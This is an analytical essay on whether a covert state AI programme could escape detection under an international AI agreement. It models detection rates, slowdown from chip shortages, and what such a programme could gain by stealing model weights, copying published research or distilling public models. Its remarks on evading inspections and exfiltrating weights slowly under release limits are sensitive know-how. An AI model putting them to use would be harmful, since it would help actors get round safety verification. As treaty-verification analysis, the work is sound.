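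National intelligence agencies can look for all of these signs at once, without the suspected state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on them too. Scher nevertheless expects AI research to be harder to find than earlier weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres take up much space. About half of the new methods behind two leading models came from experiments that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and he considers experiments that small effectively undetectable. Testing whether such methods work at full scale takes many more chips and is easier to notice.

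### From a detection rate to a chance of survival

If a programme has the same chance *h* of being detected each year, its chance of staying secret is 1 − *h* for one year and (1 − *h*)^*T* for *T* years.

| Detection rate per year | Still secret after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

Even with a 20% chance of detection each year, a programme that needs only three years has about a 51% chance of finishing undetected. For a programme that needs ten years, that chance falls to about 11%.

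Very little has been published on what the rate would be. One participant in the online discussion of Plan A thought it over 70% likely that espionage would uncover a covert project, but he gave no time limit. A 70% chance over ten years implies a rate of about 11% a year (1 − 0.3^(1/10)), and over five years it implies about 21%. He was also imagining a stricter agreement than Plan A, one in which the great powers had dismantled their chip supply chains, so his figure may be too high for an agreement that lets AI development continue.

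An assessor can also calculate the rate by combining separate sources of detection. If satellites and power records had a 2% chance of exposing the programme each year, whistleblowers 5% and spies another 5%, the combined rate would be about 12% (1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95). This assumes that the sources fail independently, but a state with excellent counterintelligence would probably suppress whistleblowers and spies together. Hiding the programme from one source can also make another more likely to expose it. Baker and colleagues give the example of using unusual construction work to hide a site from satellites, which brings in contractors who might report it.

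Uncertainty about the annual detection rate makes long survival more likely than the average rate suggests. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. The programme's chance of lasting ten years is then about 35%, the average of 60% at the lower rate and 11% at the higher. Using the average rate of 12.5% would give only 26%. An assessor who puts a single best guess into the formula will therefore tend to overestimate the chance of catching the programme.

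The detection rate would also change over time. Moving chips, building sites and recruiting staff all create evidence, so the programme may be most likely to be detected in its first year or two. If those years came before the agreement, the programme could get through its most visible stage while the detection rate was still low.

### How long other secret programmes lasted

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The convention came into force in 1975, with no inspectors to enforce it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States raised the possibility of a violation the next year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible. The convincing evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir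 Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain.

Iraq began a secret uranium enrichment programme in about 1982, after Israel bombed its reactor, while the IAEA continued to check the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Allison and Herzog say the safeguards largely missed the programme. Inspectors uncovered it in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave them much wider powers.

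Iran's enrichment plants were exposed sooner. An Iranian opposition group revealed the one at Natanz in 2002, about two years after construction began. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building another inside a mountain at Fordow. Work there had begun about three years earlier, and the three countries' intelligence agencies had known about it for some time.

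| Programme or site | Start of secret work or breach | Exposed | Years | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 (treaty in force) | 1989 | 14 | Defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspections after a war |
| Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 | Opposition group |
| Fordow | About 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Foreign intelligence |

These four cases were concealed for a combined 28 years, which implies about a 14% chance of discovery each year. At that rate, a programme would have a 21% chance of staying secret for ten years. But Natanz and Fordow were buildings within a larger Iranian programme, which began work on enrichment in 1985 and was exposed about 17 years later, in 2002. Counting programmes instead of buildings gives three discoveries in 40 years, or 7.5% a year, and raises the chance of staying secret for ten years to 46%.

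Iraq's programme might have stayed secret longer if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. Counting its nine years as a period without discovery leaves two discoveries in 40 years. That implies a 5% chance of discovery each year, and a 60% chance of staying secret for a decade.

These few cases can't settle the question, and they are biased because the table omits any programme that was never found. But an AI agreement like the one MIRI proposes would have far more intrusive inspections than any of these states faced. A reasonable starting range seems to be 5% to 15%, with higher figures only for an agreement that lets inspectors go anywhere. A covert AI programme might also need much less time than these programmes had.

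### False alarms and the standard of proof

Inspectors looking for one hidden site will also flag many innocent ones. Suppose they screen 1,000 data centres, a number within the published range for those above 10 MW, and one contains a covert programme. If the screening has a 90% chance of flagging that one and wrongly flags 5% of the others, there will be about 50 false alarms, and any flagged site will have less than a 2% chance of being the covert one. Among 30,000 smaller sites, the same error rate would produce 1,500 false alarms.

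Somebody then has to visit the flagged buildings, and governments have disagreed about such inspections before. In the nuclear test ban talks, American negotiators wanted inspections inside the Soviet Union because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union, which suspected that inspectors would spy, offered two or three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August allowed underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory.

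The number of visits would matter just as much for AI. Inspecting 51 suspicious buildings would take a little over seven years at seven visits a year, 17 years at three a year, and about a year at one a week. Inspectors would find the programme sooner if they could rank the buildings by suspicion, and later if the programme could move.

Governments can also become convinced that a secret programme exists when it doesn't. After missing a real nuclear programme in Iraq before 1991, American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding it. The United States and its allies invaded the following year and found no such programme. A government that remembers this may want very strong evidence before it accuses a nuclear-armed rival of breaking an AI treaty, particularly if the response might involve force.

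A demanding standard of proof lowers the detection rate. Suppose the consortium has a 20% chance each year of finding a serious lead, but can confirm only half of its leads to a standard that its members will accept. The annual chance of confirmed detection is then 10%, and the programme's chance of lasting ten years rises from 11% to 35%. Confirmation was harder in the Soviet case, where nine years passed between the first public accusation and Pasechnik's defection.

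The parties could make violations easier to prove by agreeing in advance what would count as one. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so that a state could not block an inspection and then argue that nothing had been proved. This would shorten disputes over access, although a state with legitimate military secrets might also refuse an inspection.

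## Estimating how fast it could advance on few chips

A covert programme would have a fair chance of overtaking the consortium before anyone exposed it if it needed three years, but very little chance if it needed thirty. The time it needs depends mostly on how much research it can do with its chips, and economists' models of research offer a way to estimate this.

### A model of research progress

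A simple version of these models has one equation:

*g* = *k* · *A*^(−β) · *R*^λ

*A* is software efficiency, or how much capability developers get from each unit of compute. If *A* doubles, they can train an equally capable model with half the compute. *g* is the growth rate of *A*. *R* is research input, which includes the researchers' work and the compute for their experiments. *k* is a constant that converts research input into growth.

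β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling *A* halves the growth rate, so research has to expand just to keep up its pace. λ measures the returns to more research input. If λ were 1, twice the input would give twice the growth rate. It is probably lower, because large research efforts duplicate some of their work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input raises the growth rate by only 41%.

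Suppose that compute is what limits research, so that *R* rises and falls in proportion to it. If the consortium has *D* times as much research compute as the covert programme (*D* being the compute deficit), the programme advances *D*^λ times more slowly from the same starting point. This is the slowdown factor. It also applies to the total time, because the equation implies that improving efficiency from *A*₀ to *A*₁ with constant research input takes

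*T* = (*A*₁^β − *A*₀^β) / (β · *k* · *R*^λ)

Everything in this formula except *R* is the same for both sides, so the programme's time is *D*^λ times the consortium's. β cancels out because both sides face the same increasingly difficult ideas.

In Plan A's storyline, a covert programme has 500,000 H100e, while the rest of the world uses about 100 million for AI research. This 200-fold deficit gives a slowdown factor of about 5 if λ is 0.3, 14 if it is 0.5 and 41 if it is 0.7. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of hidden stock, including Plan A's median of 1.5 million and the 6 million that would result if the programme matched the smugglers' 3% share.

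| Hidden stock (H100e) | Compute deficit | Slowdown if λ = 0.3 | If λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 22 | 78 |
| 500,000 | 200 | 4.9 | 14 | 41 |
| 1.5 million | 67 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 19 |
| 2.8 million | 36 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 12 |
| 6 million | 17 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 7.2 |

Uncertainty about λ affects this estimate more than uncertainty about the number of chips. Tripling the assumed stock from 500,000 to 1.5 million chips raises the programme's estimated speed by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, but lowering the assumed λ from 0.7 to 0.3 raises it about eightfold.

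The slowdown factor covers only research, but a programme with fewer chips is also limited to smaller training runs. If both sides gave the same share of their chips to training, the programme's largest run would be 200 times smaller than the consortium's. To train an equally capable model in the same time, the programme would need methods 200 times as efficient. That is nearly five years of progress at the historical rate of about threefold a year, so the table probably understates how far behind the programme would be.

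The secret programme's training runs would still be very large by past standards. At Epoch AI's rate of about 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations per H100e per day, 500,000 H100e could repeat GPT-4's training run in about nine hours.

### Plan A's forecast

The AI Futures Project built a more detailed model of covert programmes for Plan A. A participant in the project's online discussion calculated from the model that, in the storyline with 500,000 H100e, the programme would reach superintelligence in about 2044, a year after its AI surpassed the top human experts. An open race would have reached superintelligence in about 2031, roughly a year after the agreement took effect. The participant asked why the programme would need more than ten years to do what an open race would have done in about one.

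The AI Futures Project did not dispute these dates in its reply. It explained that compute is a key driver of progress and that the programme has very little, and it gave the figures behind the deficit of 200.

Taking about 14 years to do one year's work is a slowdown factor of 14, which is what the simple equation gives when λ is 0.5. The match is only approximate because the dates are rounded. If the race had six months left, the slowdown would be 28 and λ about 0.63, while with two years left, the slowdown would be 7 and λ about 0.37. Plan A's model also includes ideas from outside the programme, so a programme working alone would presumably be slower.

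According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A also calculates that a programme with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to finish. This figure is harder to reproduce. In 2029, 1.5% would be 3 million H100e, a 33-fold deficit. With λ at 0.5 and one year of work left, the programme would finish in about six years. It would take more than a decade only if λ were at least 0.66, or if more than a year of work remained when the agreement started. Astral Codex Ten may have combined the cautious figure for hidden chips with a time that Plan A gives for a smaller programme.

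The storyline's hidden stock of 500,000 H100e is also more reassuring than Plan A's own central estimate of 1.5 million. With the larger stock, the same calculation gives about eight years, so a programme that started in 2030 would reach superintelligence in 2038, two years before the date Plan A sets for the rest of the world.

Chip failures would delay these dates. If 15% of the remaining chips fail each year and λ is 0.5, the programme's research slows by about 8% a year. Even with unlimited time, it could do only as much research as it would have done in 12.3 years at its original speed. A programme that needed 14 years at that speed would therefore never finish without new chips or outside help. If only 5% fail each year, it would finish in about 18 years. The median programme, which needs eight years without failures, would take about nine at the lower failure rate and 13 at the higher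 one.

### How much compute research needs

The best evidence that research needs little compute comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original paper on each innovation to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. For example, the team that invented the transformer trained all its models on a single machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total.

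MIRI infers from this data that about two-thirds of the innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s, the size at which its draft treaty would require owners to register a cluster. About two-thirds also used fewer than 10²² operations. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Barnett's figures leave out much of the work. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and many don't include the later tests that showed a method still worked in larger models. The catalogue also omits whatever the leading companies kept secret, as well as improvements to post-training. On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to economise on it. Barnett expects people with less compute would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

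Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the power of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A programme with 500,000 H100s could still run 500 such projects at once. Eight more years of the same growth in hardware would bring the median to about 440,000, nearly the programme's whole stock. That is a long extrapolation, and requirements may have grown partly because more chips were available.

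Barnett's data therefore suggest that a covert programme would, for years, have enough chips to run almost any single experiment. But λ depends on how many experiments it could run at once, which the data don't show. A laboratory that can test 20 ideas a month will probably find fewer good ones than one that can test 4,000, even if every idea can be tested on 16 chips.

Other work suggests that methods developed on a few chips may bring little benefit until they are used on many. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that improvement came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced components of a small modern model with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. The changes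 they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that other known innovations added less than another tenfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained at small scale.

The missing gains seem to appear only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older type of network, at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. By extrapolation, its advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. They attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose value depends on scale: the switch to transformers and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data.

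A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, while a hundredfold gain is only about 1.5-fold a year. A developer who had stayed at small scale throughout would therefore have progressed about half as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as one whose compute kept growing. A covert programme's compute would stay fixed or shrink, so it might face a similar handicap in addition to running fewer experiments.

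However, a programme with 500,000 H100e could train far larger models than those in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, which had at most 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model. It could get the full benefit of every method that helped at GPT-4's scale. It would miss out only on methods that require a larger scale than it could reach, and nobody knows how much of the remaining progress depends on those.

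The two studies are compatible because they measure different compute requirements. Inventing the transformer took little compute, but its advantage was largest in training runs that used a lot of it. A covert programme could probably come up with ideas at close to the consortium's rate per researcher, then struggle to find out which of them worked at scale. This suggests that λ is well above zero, but not its exact value.

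MIRI's draft treaty would make testing at scale even harder. Anyone using more than 10²² operations to train a model on monitored chips would have to submit the code, and inspectors would check it against a list of approved methods, so a new technique would stand out. This would stop a programme from using declared data centres for its tests, but it would do little about a large hidden stock of chips. Even 10,000 hidden H100e could perform 10²² operations in about 13 minutes.

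### Whether researchers can replace chips

The slowdown factors above assume that research input falls in proportion to compute. A programme with many good researchers might slow down less, if they could make up for running fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a laboratory that is short of one can largely compensate with the other. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input holds everything back. If the two inputs have equal weight, research input is

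*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

with *L* for labour and *C* for research compute, each measured relative to the consortium's. Suppose a covert programme has as many researchers as the consortium but 200 times less compute. If σ is 2, its research input is only 3.5 times lower, and with λ at 0.5 it advances about 1.9 times more slowly. If σ is 0.5, its input is about 100 times lower and it advances 10 times more slowly. These values of σ are illustrative, but they show that the answer could decide whether a shortage of chips is a nuisance or a severe obstacle.

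Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline model found that compute and labour were substitutes. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of state-of-the-art models, found that they were complements. The second seems more relevant to a programme that has to test its ideas at the frontier, but because the result reverses with the choice of model, it is weak evidence for either view. The data also covered only four companies, all of which expanded both inputs over the period.

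Besides compute for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and the compute needed to train and run models as possible constraints. Extra AI researchers would achieve less and less if any of these stayed scarce.

If AI became better than people at choosing which experiments to run, a programme could get more research out of its hidden chips. The consortium at full speed could do the same, so the slowdown factor would stay the same but would multiply a shorter time. The programme would gain relative to the consortium only if the agreement stopped the consortium from using AI in this way. In that case, an AI that doubled the research from each chip would cut a deficit from 200 to 100, and the slowdown at λ = 0.5 from 14 to 10.

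None of these studies measures λ directly. Values from 0.3 to 0.7 seem defensible, and 0.5 is a reasonable central guess mainly because it is in the middle and roughly reproduces Plan A's forecast. An assessor should calculate results for the whole range. With 1.5 million hidden H100e, each remaining year of work would take between 3.5 and 19 years.

### Starting after AI research is automated

The slowdown factor multiplies the time the remaining work would otherwise take, so the covert programme's delay depends on how close AI is to superintelligence when the agreement is signed. The programme faces many slow years if AI is still far from that point, but has very little left to do if AI is nearly there.

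The next table assumes a slowdown factor of 14 and a 10% annual chance of detection, the midpoint of the 5–15% range that past secret weapons programmes suggest.

| Work left for the consortium at full speed | Time the programme needs | Chance of staying secret that long |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 42 years | 1% |
| 1 year | 14 years | 23% |
| 6 months | 7 years | 48% |
| 3 months | 3.5 years | 69% |
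| 1 month | 14 months | 88% |

Automated AI research could move the world to the lower rows of this table very quickly. If the consortium could get from full automation to superhuman AI in three months, which is near the fast end of what Scher and colleagues expect, a secret programme that began with automated researchers would need only three and a half years with 1/200 of the consortium's compute.

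The equation shows where the speed comes from. Once AI does the research, better software means that the same chips can do more of it, so research input becomes *A* × *C*, software efficiency times physical compute. Substituting this for *R* gives

*g* = *k* · *A*^(λ−β) · *C*^λ

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even with AI doing all the work. In either case, the covert programme is *D*^λ times slower than the consortium, because both get the same benefit from better software. But if progress is accelerating, the consortium's remaining time may be so short that the programme could manage even 14 times as long.

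Automation would also remove the programme's shortage of people. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and a state could not hire many of them in secret. If each automated researcher needed ten H100e to run, half of a 500,000-chip stock would support 25,000 of them and leave the other half for experiments.

Partial automation would help much less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that complement one another, some of which only humans can do. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the automated tasks, while greater capability reduces the number of tasks that need people. As long as some tasks need people, they limit overall progress, which would slow a covert programme with a small staff more than the consortium. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and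 training, so it can't show whether automation would also overcome those shortages.

For this reason MIRI wants an agreement soon. It does not know how soon AI will be able to do enough of the research to make verification much harder. Its treaty also looks much stronger against secret programmes if governments sign early. A programme with 100,000 H100e, compared with the 10 million the world could have devoted to research, would be slowed by a factor of 10 at λ = 0.5. In the forecasts that Scher and colleagues cite, full automation is roughly two to seven years away, so the programme would need about 20 to 70 years to automate its research.

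The AI Futures Project is less confident. It imagined a covert programme that still had 100,000 chips after the world had dismantled its chip supply chain under an agreement. By 2040 the programme might have improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 since 2030 and be a few years from automating AI research. Superintelligence would probably follow within a few more years. The algorithmic improvement works out to about 26–58% a year, which is far below the historical rate but fast enough to matter if negotiators were still arguing about how to restart development. The AI Futures Project thought the outcome of such a situation was not obvious.

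The estimate of 20 to 70 years also assumes that the programme starts with current methods and finds every later improvement by itself. It would need much less time if it could copy the consortium's more advanced work.

### A sudden, highly efficient algorithm

All these estimates assume steady progress, but a single discovery could be worth years of it. Suppose a covert programme normally makes its algorithms 50% more efficient each year. Discovering an algorithm ten times as efficient would save it nearly six years, and one a hundred times as efficient would save it more than eleven.

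One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion thinks Plan A would probably fail when researchers who were free to share their ideas eventually published a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could produce superhuman AI. Restricting large data centres would not prevent this, so the critic would restrict the spread of research instead. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials both learned of such an algorithm while overseeing each other's laboratories, either government could run it in secret.

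Astral Codex Ten treats training methods that need less computing power as a separate threat from hidden chips. It argues that once someone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware found in a university, no agreement between mutually suspicious powers can work, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

Plan A tries to make such a discovery less likely by steering companies toward progress through more compute. It also requires them to publish their methods, so they have less to gain from inventing new ones. A podcast host who interviewed one of the plan's authors, and who joined the AI Futures Project's discussion, said that author has accepted that regulators will have to do most of the slowing of algorithmic progress. Another participant in that discussion doubted that regulators could slow it by more than a factor of two. He expected small agencies to be slow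 to notice which new technique mattered, and national leaders to be reluctant to start a diplomatic fight over it.

The history of algorithms is somewhat reassuring. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the largest improvements of the past decade helped big training runs much more than small ones. Another advance like the transformer would therefore help the consortium more than it would help a programme with 200 times less compute. But their account rests on only two large changes, both within one approach to AI. The critics are worried about a different approach, and past scaling trends are little evidence of whether one exists.

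This risk needs its own annual probability. A lower λ can't represent it, because λ describes how steady research responds to more input. A 1% annual chance of such a discovery amounts to about 10% over the ten years of Plan A, and a 5% annual chance to about 40%. Nobody has a good basis for choosing between these figures. After a large enough jump, the size of the hidden stock would hardly matter, because a few thousand chips that inspectors had missed might be enough.

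## Accounting for what it can copy from the consortium

The slowdown factor applies only to research that a covert programme does for itself. It could save a lot of time by copying the consortium, but only on work that the consortium had already done. The estimate therefore needs two parts:

time needed = time to copy the consortium's work + slowdown factor × work left beyond it

We measure the remaining work by the number of years the consortium would take to do it at full speed. Suppose three years of work remain before superintelligence when the agreement starts, and the slowdown factor is 14. A secret programme working alone would need 42 years. If the consortium slowly does two years' worth of the work under its capability ceiling, and the programme copies all of it, one year's worth remains. The programme would still need 14 years to do it, because nobody has done that work yet and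 so there is nothing to copy.

### Research methods

The programme can use published or stolen research to make its software more efficient. Software efficiency has historically improved about threefold a year. At that rate, the consortium would take about two years to find methods that give a tenfold gain. A programme 14 times slower would take 29 years to find them itself, but it might need only months to reproduce them from a good description.

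A new model architecture can fit in a short paper, but other improvements consist of huge datasets, which are harder to copy. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, by the team behind Plan A, gives "very rough" estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three sets of rules: 67% if companies publish nearly everything, 47% if auditors release edited reports, and 14% if researchers can't leave the site or communicate with anyone outside. Its writers say they are not security experts.

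The next table applies these shares to the example above, with a 10% annual chance of detection.

| Share of the consortium's two years' work that leaks | Work left | Time the programme needs | Chance of staying secret that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 42 years | 1% |
| 14% | 2.7 years | 38 years | 2% |
| 47% | 2.1 years | 29 years | 5% |
| 67% | 1.7 years | 23 years | 9% |
| All | 1 year | 14 years | 23% |

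If the consortium published nearly everything, the programme would save about 15 years compared with the strictest secrecy. The table leaves out the time spent copying and assumes the consortium makes its discoveries before the programme needs them. If the consortium advanced very slowly, the programme would have to wait or do the work itself.

### Stolen weights

A model's weights contain the results of all the research, data and computing that went into training it, including unpublished improvements. The files can be terabytes in size, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that copying them is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access.

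Suppose the consortium trains a model on 5 million H100e for 100 days. A covert programme with 500,000 H100e would need 1,000 days to repeat the run, even if it knew the whole recipe and used every chip. With stolen weights, it could start using the model at once. If the model could do AI research, it could also do the work of the programme's research staff. But to build something better, the programme would have to run its own experiments and a large training run on the same 500,000 H100e.

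Protecting weights from a major government would be difficult. The highest of the five security levels that the research organisation RAND has defined for AI models is meant to withstand spy agencies with more than 1,000 people working on the theft. Plan A would prevent anyone from viewing the weights directly and limit what each research site releases to the public to about one megabyte per second. A two-terabyte file would take 23 days to leave at that rate, so the limit alone would not stop a patient thief. The public record of everything released would make theft harder. However, the weights would also have to be sent to the separate data centres that serve customers, which would give a thief more places to steal them from.

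Plan A predicts that stolen weights would greatly speed up a covert programme, but says a theft wouldn't necessarily make the plan fail. It says strong protection is probably necessary once AI matches top human experts.

A programme starting today could get close to the frontier without stealing anything. Some developers release their models' weights for anyone to download, and Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Plan A would ban further releases of advanced open-weight models, but it could not recall the copies that people already have.

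### Training on a stronger model's outputs

A developer can also train its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with those companies and wants tighter export controls, but OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice.

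Distillation can replace some of the work of creating good training data. It gives the programme less than stolen weights would, because the programme still has to train a model, and Anthropic points out that this takes a minimum amount of compute. Distillation also works best for catching up, because training on the answers of a model at the consortium's ceiling can bring another model up to that ceiling but helps little in going beyond it.

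Stopping distillation entirely would probably require keeping the best models from the public. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure nobody can extract sensitive information from it. Plan A still requires public access to frontier models, because people learn more about a model by using it than by reading test results.

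A programme might also use the consortium's public models to do AI research. In the comments on *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, one of the plan's authors argued that monitoring of those models would make this very hard to hide.

### The gap between American and Chinese developers

China, which had about a tenth of the world's compute at the end of 2025, is the best real example of a follower with fewer chips. The gap may be growing. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei will make 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating an American advantage of about 11 to 1 if the United States tightens its controls.

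The gap in capability is much smaller. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. More recently, Ahmed (November 2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

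The two countries look almost equal on other measures. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% by October.

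Two models can get similar scores on an easy test even when one is months behind the other. On one mathematics competition, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 100%. On a programming test that CAISI had not published, the scores were 44% and 78%. DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI works for one side of this rivalry, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and its estimate is close to Epoch's. An assessor should therefore use a lag of seven to nine months rather than the percentage gap.

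That lag is shorter than the simple growth model predicts for developers working alone. Suppose the two countries had been level at the start of 2023 and American developers had ten times as much research compute. The model's λ measures how strongly research speeds up with more input. If λ were 0.5, Chinese developers would have advanced about a third as fast and been two years behind after three years. Even if λ were 0.3, they would have been a year and a half behind.

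Copying is the most likely reason that Chinese developers stayed so close to American ones. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, and that slowing the United States would therefore slow China. The history fits this fairly well, because a developer that copies everything after a few months stays a few months behind, while one that works alone with fewer chips falls further behind each year.

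A less reassuring explanation is that chips matter less than the model assumes. If Chinese developers had copied nothing, a lag of eight months after three years would imply a λ of only about 0.1. A covert programme with 200 times less compute than the consortium would then progress more than half as fast. The evidence of copying makes it unlikely that Chinese developers copied nothing, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so their true deficit may be smaller than tenfold. But an assessor who thinks much of China's progress was independent should use a lower λ for covert programmes too.

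The Chinese example is good evidence that a developer can follow with relatively few resources, but not that it can take the lead, because American developers kept producing advances to follow. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. If American developers had stopped in 2024, Chinese developers would have had to make the later advances themselves, and nobody knows how long that would have taken. A covert programme would also have to make its own advances once it reached the consortium's ceiling, probably with a much larger compute deficit than Chinese developers have had and without being able to recruit openly.

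### The argument over publishing all research

Plan A would give a covert programme a lot to copy. Companies would have to be open about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look* (2026), though they could also keep some training data and technical settings private. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and experiment on the latest models.

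*AI 2040 Transparency Plan* accepts that methods will probably leak to covert programmes. Its main remedy is to reduce the number of methods that companies discover, partly by removing the commercial advantage of keeping them secret. For example, companies now have an incentive to develop models that reason in a form humans can't read, in case a rival does it first. The plan argues that they would feel less pressure to do so if they could see that no rival was trying.

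Regulators would also limit new algorithms directly, so that most progress came from larger training runs. This would leave a covert programme less to copy, because it can copy the consortium's methods but not its data centres. Suppose the consortium's models improve as much as they would from a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. If all of this improvement came from better methods and two-thirds of it leaked (on a logarithmic scale), the programme would get a 100-fold gain. If 100-fold came from more compute and only tenfold from better methods, the same leak would give the programme less than a fivefold gain.

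A drawback of relying on compute is that anyone who seized the additional chips could use them. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* discusses a version that would limit compute instead of algorithms and be easier to enforce. It would leave fewer chips to seize, but more of the consortium's progress would then come from algorithms, which can leak.

Critics object that covert programmes would receive every published insight for free. One critic of the AI Futures Project quotes at length an example from Plan A's own story. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job. Plan A concedes that this would be "a huge gift" to any covert programme. The American and Chinese leaders argue and eventually ban the technique, but by then its early results are public. The critic complains that the plan has no procedure for settling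 such disputes. Even a good procedure would not stop the leak if the results were published before the dispute was settled.

Some participants in the AI Futures Project's discussion also doubt that publication would discourage much research. One argued that the first company to use a new method would still benefit, and that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous. Another relayed the argument that researchers like to publish, which is why DeepMind and the early OpenAI had to let them. Publication could therefore attract talent to the research that Plan A is meant to slow. Partly because of this argument, one Plan A author decided to rely mainly on regulators.

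That seems right, so an assessor should base the estimate of leaked research on how well regulators could hold back new methods, and shouldn't lower it just because companies would gain less from secrecy.

The authors still favour publication because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert programmes. If the research were public, outside experts could check whether a model was safe and whether a company was breaking the rules. In the comments on *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, one author estimated around a 10% chance that a covert programme would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by then.

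In Planned Obsolescence, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes a similar case for publication but calls it "a very tall order". Publication would wipe out much of the value of the companies' intellectual property and give up a large part of the American lead over China. The researcher expects governments to settle for a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors. Less research would then leak, but fewer people could spot violations.

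### The case for secrecy

The strictest option in *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would confine researchers and auditors to a secure data centre. The paper considers this extremely difficult, because people can memorise an algorithm and leave with it. Outsiders would also have to trust auditors who were barred from telling them anything useful. If researchers could go home, the paper expects them to report most of the methods to their governments.

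The critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion who feared that a highly efficient algorithm could appear suddenly would restrict research much more widely. Only people with security clearances could work on advanced AI, and sharing what they learned would be a serious crime. The critic thinks such rules could last because the United States has restricted publication about military radar since the Second World War. The rules would also slow the whole field, since many of its advances, including the transformer, spread because companies gave them away. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the rules would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

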